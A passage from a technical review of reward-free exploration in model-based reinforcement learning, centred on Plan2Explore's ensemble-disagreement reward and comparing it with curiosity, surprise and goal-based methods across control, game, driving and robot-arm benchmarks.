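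Training a policy makes this worse, because the policy learns to steer toward whatever the model overrates, a problem researchers call model exploitation. An explorer that seeks disagreement is especially exposed to it. If the world model predicts a state that cannot exist, such as a cup halfway through a table, the five predictors were not trained on anything similar and may disagree strongly, so the actor learns to aim for that impossible state.

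Plan2Explore has a partial remedy because the agent tries out its plan in the environment. The attempt wastes an episode, but it produces real data about what happens when the arm presses the cup down, and the next round of training corrects the model. Shyam and colleagues make a similar argument for MAX, in which disagreement leads the agent to collect more data where the models are hard to train. The remedy fails when all the predictors share an error, because they then agree and the agent has no reason to check.

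An agent that must learn from a fixed set of recordings cannot check at all. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, therefore give disagreement the opposite sign. Their method trains several models of how the internal state changes, and the policy maximises

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where r is the task reward, u is the disagreement between the models, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy stays close to situations that the recordings cover. If u were always at least as large as a suitable measure of the model's error, a policy's score in the penalised model would never exceed its score in reality. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such guarantee in practice and use disagreement as a heuristic.

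### Novel and dangerous states

A reward for disagreement does not penalize harm. If a robot has never driven off a ledge, its models may disagree about what would happen, and the robot would then be rewarded for trying it. If a fatal accident ends the episode, an agent that plans far ahead has an indirect reason for caution, because it would lose the novelty it could have found in the remaining time. That reason is weak when little else is left to explore, and it is absent in the control tasks used for Plan2Explore, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the simulated robot falls.

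In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) studied the danger in a small grid world where stepping into lava ended the episode and ice made the agent slip in random directions. The agent had to leave its starting corner through a gap between walls and lava. It could then reach a larger area by a short route across ice or a longer, reliable one.

The first agent tested was a simple one that stored its knowledge in a table. It discovered more of the grid when rewarded for information gain than with any other reward tested, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn how the ice behaved and slipped into the lava. Another agent pursued empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. It never died, but it also never left its starting state. An agent that pursued the sum of the two rewards explored most of the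 grid and found more new states per death. Combining the rewards helped less when the third version of Dreamer replaced the table.

These deaths are only indirect evidence about Plan2Explore, since Mantiuk and colleagues did not use ensemble disagreement. Their table-based agent used counts to calculate how much the next observation would change its transition probabilities. Their Dreamer agent measured information gain as the difference between the internal state predicted before a new image and the state inferred from it. This difference can be calculated only after the image arrives and stays high when outcomes are random, so it behaves much like surprise. In one environment, the Dreamer agent became fixated on walls that moved at random. Disagreement should fade there, and an agent that used it might spend less time on the ice. But disagreement would still give the agent no basis for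 treating an unexplored lava tile differently from an unexplored floor tile.

### Variance among sampled futures

A planner can seek variance among the futures generated by a single model, as well as disagreement between several models. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that turns random noise into a possible future internal state, so different noise gives a different future for the same actions. The planner draws ten futures for each candidate sequence of actions. It scores a sequence higher when its futures lie close to an image of the goal, and adds a bonus for the variance among them.

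In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to find a fridge. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the bonus raised successes from 1 in 6 attempts to 5 in 6. When the fridge was almost fully visible, it lowered them from 21 in 22 to 19 in 22. There were few attempts, but the results fit the idea that a robot benefits from looking around only when the goal is hidden.

This variance reflects both the model's ignorance and the noise in the outcome. Feng and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained model, it estimates the true variance of the future given what the robot has seen and is about to do. For the action that leads to 0 or 10 at even odds, a perfect model would keep generating both outcomes, so the variance would stay at 25 however often the agent tried it, while an ensemble's disagreement would fall toward zero. Feng and colleagues relate their bonus to information gain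 by treating the random noise as the unknown that the robot is trying to learn. All randomness in the outcome then counts as information, even when the robot learns nothing from it. A robot watching television static would keep receiving the bonus indefinitely, and their experiments did not include this case.

But an ensemble might not lead the robot to the fridge. Suppose all five predictors have trained on thousands of kitchens in which the fridge is on the left half the time. They would all predict the same average view for a turn to the left, so their disagreement would be close to zero, even though the robot hasn't located the fridge in this kitchen. It could do that by looking once, but not by training on more data.

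## Solving new tasks with the learned world model

After exploring, the agent can reuse its world model and its recorded episodes. To learn a task from them, it also needs a reward function, which scores each moment of behaviour. For example, Sekar and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah for running backward. The reward rises in proportion to backward speed and reaches its maximum of 1 at 10 metres per second.

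### From a reward function to a policy

The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply the reward function to the recorded episodes, so that every recorded moment has a score.
2. Train a reward predictor, a network that estimates the score from the world model's internal state.
3. Train a new actor and value network in imagination, as during exploration, but with the predicted task reward in place of disagreement.
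4. Run the resulting policy in the real environment and measure how well it does.

For zero-shot adaptation, the agent stops there. For few-shot adaptation, it adds the new episode to its recordings and repeats the steps. "Zero-shot" means no new interaction with the environment, but the agent still trains a reward predictor, an actor and a value network for each task.

The agent needs the predictor because imagined trajectories consist of internal states, which a rule about metres per second can't score directly. The first step also requires another source for the cheetah's speed or the score, because the images don't directly give the speed. A simulator can supply it exactly, but on a physical robot somebody would have to measure it.

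The predictor also depends on what the agent did while exploring. If a robot arm never dropped a cup into the bin, every recorded score for that task is 0. The predictor then learns to output 0 everywhere, so the actor can't learn the task from it, even if the world model could simulate the drop correctly.

An agent can reuse exploratory recordings without a world model. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) also assigned rewards to reward-free recordings after collecting them, but then trained policies directly on those recordings. On this varied data, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms matched or beat algorithms designed for fixed recordings. A world model also lets the agent practise sequences of actions that it never recorded.

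### Twenty control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that includes a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The agents saw only 64-by-64-pixel images. The researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds.

In the zero-shot test, the reward-free agents explored for 3.5 million steps before learning the task. Dreamer, which served as the yardstick, received the task reward throughout its own 3.5 million steps. In the few-shot test described earlier, Dreamer had the task reward for all 1.15 million steps instead of only the last 150,000. The average scores, out of 1,000, were:

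| Test | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random data | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 20 tasks | 563.6 | 489.3 | 342.1 | 694.8 |
| Few-shot, 8 tasks | 643.7 | 538.0 | 155.2 | 700.3 |

The curiosity and random-data agents used the same kind of world model as Plan2Explore, so the agents differed mainly in how they collected data. The curiosity agent's reward was the world model's training loss, a form of surprise.

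Sekar and colleagues write that Plan2Explore "almost matches" Dreamer, which is fair for the eight tasks they selected for the few-shot test but generous for the full set of twenty. Plan2Explore's average score was 92% of Dreamer's in the few-shot test and 81% in the zero-shot test, which covered all twenty tasks. Much of the difference between those percentages comes from the choice of tasks. In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore averaged 637 against Dreamer's 702 (91%) on the eight selected tasks and 515 against 690 (75%) on the other twelve.

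Plan2Explore scored far lower than Dreamer on some tasks, with 183 against 921 at making the four-legged robot walk and 67 against 438 on the harder of two reaching tasks. It beat Dreamer on two tasks, making a one-legged robot hop (433 against 337) and spinning an object with a finger (655 against 334). But an agent trained on random data scored 677 at the spinning task, so that result probably reflects Dreamer's poor performance more than good exploration.

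Among the reward-free agents, Plan2Explore had the highest zero-shot score on 10 of the 20 tasks, curiosity on six, and random data on four. Plan2Explore's average lead over curiosity was 74 points, and half of it came from the pendulum, where Plan2Explore scored 793 and curiosity scored 57. In the few-shot test, curiosity scored 378 on the pendulum after much less exploration. With only three seeds, it is hard to say how much of the average lead would remain if the experiment were repeated.

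The scores also don't measure the training steps that exploring first could save across several tasks. Training Dreamer separately on the walker's three tasks (standing, walking and running) takes 10.5 million steps in total, whereas one exploration run of 3.5 million steps could in principle serve all three.

Sekar and colleagues tested this kind of reuse with the cheetah. They trained Dreamer to run forward, then used the data it had collected to learn running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward, without further interaction. Dreamer did well at running forward but about as badly as random exploration on the three new tasks. Plan2Explore did better than Dreamer on all three. An agent trained to run forward collects little data about other movements, so its world model predicts flips poorly.

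The cheetah test supports exploring without a task in mind. It is weaker evidence for using disagreement in particular, because the only other exploration method tested was random action.

### How much of the credit belongs to disagreement

Plan2Explore combines a reward with a world model, and later experiments help separate their effects. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) set up a common test for reward-free exploration. It uses the walker, the four-legged robot and a Jaco robot arm, with four tasks for each. An agent explores for up to 2 million steps and then has 100,000 steps to learn a task.

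Laskin and colleagues first tested eight exploration rewards without a world model, reusing the explorer's policy and value network for the task. The best methods scored 40–70% as high as an agent trained at length on the task. In half of the 18 comparisons of groups of methods, longer exploration did not improve the result or made it worse.

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, argue that these networks transfer badly because they depend on the reward that trained them. A value network that predicts novelty is of little use for predicting how well a robot walks. A world model learns how the body moves, which stays the same when the task changes. Their results on the 12 tasks, with images as input, were:

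| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| No exploration phase, no world model | 17.7% |
| No exploration phase, world model | 28.2% |
| Disagreement, no world model | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore with improved adaptation | 88.9% |
| Improved adaptation, different exploration reward | 93.6% |

Exploring with disagreement added 21 points without a world model and 48 points with one, so most of Plan2Explore's advantage over the 2019 reward depends on a model that can use the exploratory data.

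(The 39.0% measures Disagreement against a different expert from the one used for the world-model agents. Dividing its scores by those of the second expert gives about 38%, so this hardly matters. The test also trained the disagreement agent with a standard algorithm, not with the direct gradient that Pathak's group had used on the robot arm.)

The improved adaptation added another 12 points. Rajeswar and colleagues keep the world model but discard the explorer's value network. They keep the explorer's policy only for tasks with frequent rewards, because on the arm's reaching tasks it tended to move the arm far from its starting position and away from the target. They also add a planner, which tries many sequences of actions in the world model before each real action.

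Changing the exploration reward to Latent Bayesian Surprise added the last 5 points. Mantiuk and colleagues' Dreamer agent, rewarded for the same kind of surprise, fixated on randomly moving walls. The benchmark has no such distraction, so the result doesn't test the main reason for preferring disagreement.

Rajeswar and colleagues found that many exploration rewards work well with a world model, contrary to what Sekar's group had reported. They suggest that the results differ because they adapted the competing methods more carefully. On the Jaco arm, even random actions did better than the group of methods that includes Plan2Explore.

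*PEAC*, a study of robots whose bodies vary, allows a more direct comparison of exploration rewards. *PEAC* (2024) reports results for several rewards with the same world-model agent, DreamerV2. The agents explored for 2 million steps with bodies of different mass or joint damping, then learned each task in 100,000 steps. These are their average scores on bodies they had not trained with:

| Exploration reward | Walker, new mass | Four-legged robot, new mass | Four-legged robot, new damping |
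|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 677 | 660 | 608 |
| 2017 curiosity | 648 | 696 | 590 |
| Random network distillation | 658 | 626 | 588 |
| Distance from other states | 644 | 618 | 600 |
| Latent Bayesian Surprise | 658 | 731 | 733 |

Random network distillation rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. These errors are usually larger for unfamiliar images. Averaged over the three columns, the scores are 649 for disagreement, 645 for curiosity and 707 for Latent Bayesian Surprise. The new bodies make this a test of generalisation as well as exploration, and scores varied widely. Still, disagreement has no clear lead over ordinary curiosity here. In environments with little noise, the choice between these rewards seems to matter much less than having a world model.

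A good world model may still be too inaccurate for zero-shot use. Rajeswar and colleagues took agents that had explored with Plan2Explore, gave them a reward predictor, and had them plan without any further experience. The agents generally performed poorly, but they improved when given 100,000 steps to update their models. This test differed from Sekar and colleagues' zero-shot test because the agents chose actions with a planner instead of training a new actor in imagination. It still shows that some errors in the model matter only once an agent attempts a particular task.

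### A world with more to discover

The control tasks put a single body in a simple scene. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game with a new map in every episode. The player has to find food and water, fend off monsters and make tools, and some achievements depend on others. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron.

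Each agent played for 1 million steps. Hafner recorded how often it unlocked each of 22 achievements and combined the rates into a score that gives extra weight to rare successes. Plan2Explore scored 2.1%, random network distillation 2.0%, and random actions 1.6%. DreamerV2, which learned from the game's rewards, scored 10.0%, and human experts scored 50.5%.

Plan2Explore differed only slightly from random play overall, but it placed a table in 16% of episodes, compared with 4% for random actions, and made a wooden pickaxe in 3.3%, compared with 0.3%. It never collected iron, and it collected saplings only half as often as the random agent, perhaps because a familiar action no longer earned a reward.

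Crafter measures what the agent does while exploring. It leaves out the later stage, where Plan2Explore would use its world model to learn a task, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the control tasks. But they suggest that seeking disagreement for a million steps is a slow way to discover a long chain of useful actions.

### Goals in place of rewards

Writing a reward function is often difficult, especially when the agent sees only images. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, including Pathak, 2021) lets the user specify a task with a picture of the desired result. Its agent, LEXA, trains two policies in the same world model: an explorer that seeks disagreement, as in Plan2Explore, and an achiever that practises reaching goal images taken from the recordings.

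The achiever needs to measure how close it is to the goal. Comparing internal states works well when the goal is a body pose. But with several objects on a table, the agent can make its state look much more like the goal by moving only its arm. LEXA can instead estimate how many time steps separate the current state from the goal. Moving the arm into place takes few steps, so this measure gives more weight to the objects.

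In a simulated kitchen with a kettle, a microwave and cabinets, LEXA reached 37.5% of the goals with the time-based measure and 6.0% with the other measure. The best earlier method reached 0.2%. Two competing methods used LEXA's explorer and still reached none of the goals, so finding interesting states was not enough to reach them. In a simpler setting with blocks and bins, LEXA without its explorer failed to discover the more interesting tasks.

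Mendonca and colleagues also gave LEXA goal images for seven of the tasks used to test Plan2Explore. LEXA scored 937 on the harder reaching task and 957 at making the walker stand, compared with 67 and 331 for Plan2Explore. Both agents explored by disagreement, so Plan2Explore's low scores do not necessarily mean that disagreement was a poor way to explore. LEXA's data also gave it an advantage, because it spent half its real episodes practising goals. Its scores come from training runs that were stopped early.

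### Learning to drive without a driving reward

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) used model disagreement for exploration in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent, built on DreamerV3 with eight predictors, explored one town for 500,000 steps. Khanzada and Kwon then tested it on four routes in that town and four in another.

In their "zero-shot" test, unlike Plan2Explore's, the agent didn't train a policy for the task. They froze the exploration policy and measured how often it completed a route without a collision or a lane violation. It succeeded in 75.7% of episodes in the first town and 73.2% in the second, compared with 55.8% for random network distillation and 48.6% for the 2017 curiosity reward in the second town.

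Exploration episodes ended when the car hit something, left the road, drove in the wrong direction or crossed a lane marking. This gave the agent the indirect reason for caution described earlier, which helps explain why it drove so carefully while looking for novelty. From these rules, it probably learned much of what it would have learned from a driving reward. The agent received no directions, so it is harder to explain how it completed most episodes on both a loop of right turns and a loop of left turns.

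Khanzada and Kwon then gave each agent 10,000 steps with a task reward while keeping its world model fixed. For collision avoidance in the second town, the agent that had explored by disagreement had a 94.8% success rate, compared with 88.8% for random network distillation and 88.4% for an agent trained on the task for 510,000 steps. For lane following, random network distillation scored slightly higher than disagreement, 95.0% to 93.7%.

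The agents received simplified images in which colours marked roads, cars and other objects, and chose among nine combinations of steering and throttle. The results suggest that disagreement can help a driving model transfer to a new town, but they don't show that the model would work with real camera images or in real traffic.

### Sparse and frequent rewards

Plan2Explore's results were much more uneven in a comparison from October 2026. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, ran it on ten Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm handles objects such as boxes and pegs. Plan2Explore succeeded in 5% of test episodes on average, compared with 24% for the third version of Dreamer and 84% for Tran and Yu's own method. In Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, Plan2Explore opened a door in 85% of episodes, while Dreamer never did.

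The door task was an exception. Plan2Explore succeeded in 11% of episodes at Adroit's hammer task and in none at its pen task, while Dreamer succeeded in 60% and 19%. The Meta-World tasks also rewarded only success, whereas the Adroit tasks gave frequent rewards during training.

Tran and Yu don't say whether their Plan2Explore agent received those task rewards as well as its disagreement reward. It probably received them in some form, since an agent rewarded only for disagreement would get little reward for repeatedly opening a door it had learned to predict. Without knowing how the two rewards were combined, we can't tell whether the 5% reflects poor exploration or a poor way of learning the task afterwards. The 5% is also not comparable with the zero-shot scores from 2020.

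Tran and Yu argue that knowing how the world works is different from making progress on a task. For example, a robot arm's model might accurately predict the result of moving a peg in any of several directions, though only one direction puts the peg in the hole. Rewarding disagreement then doesn't favor that direction. Their method instead rewards states where different imagined actions lead to different predicted task scores. It compares that spread with the variation from repeating a single sequence of actions, so that randomness alone doesn't produce a large bonus.

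Adding a planner and checking its proposals before acting on them contributed much more to their method's success than the bonus did, though. On three difficult Meta-World tasks, the underlying agent succeeded in 8% of episodes, a version with a permanent bonus and no planner in 6%, and the full method in 53%. The bonus also requires a predicted task reward, so it can't guide an agent that hasn't yet been given a task.
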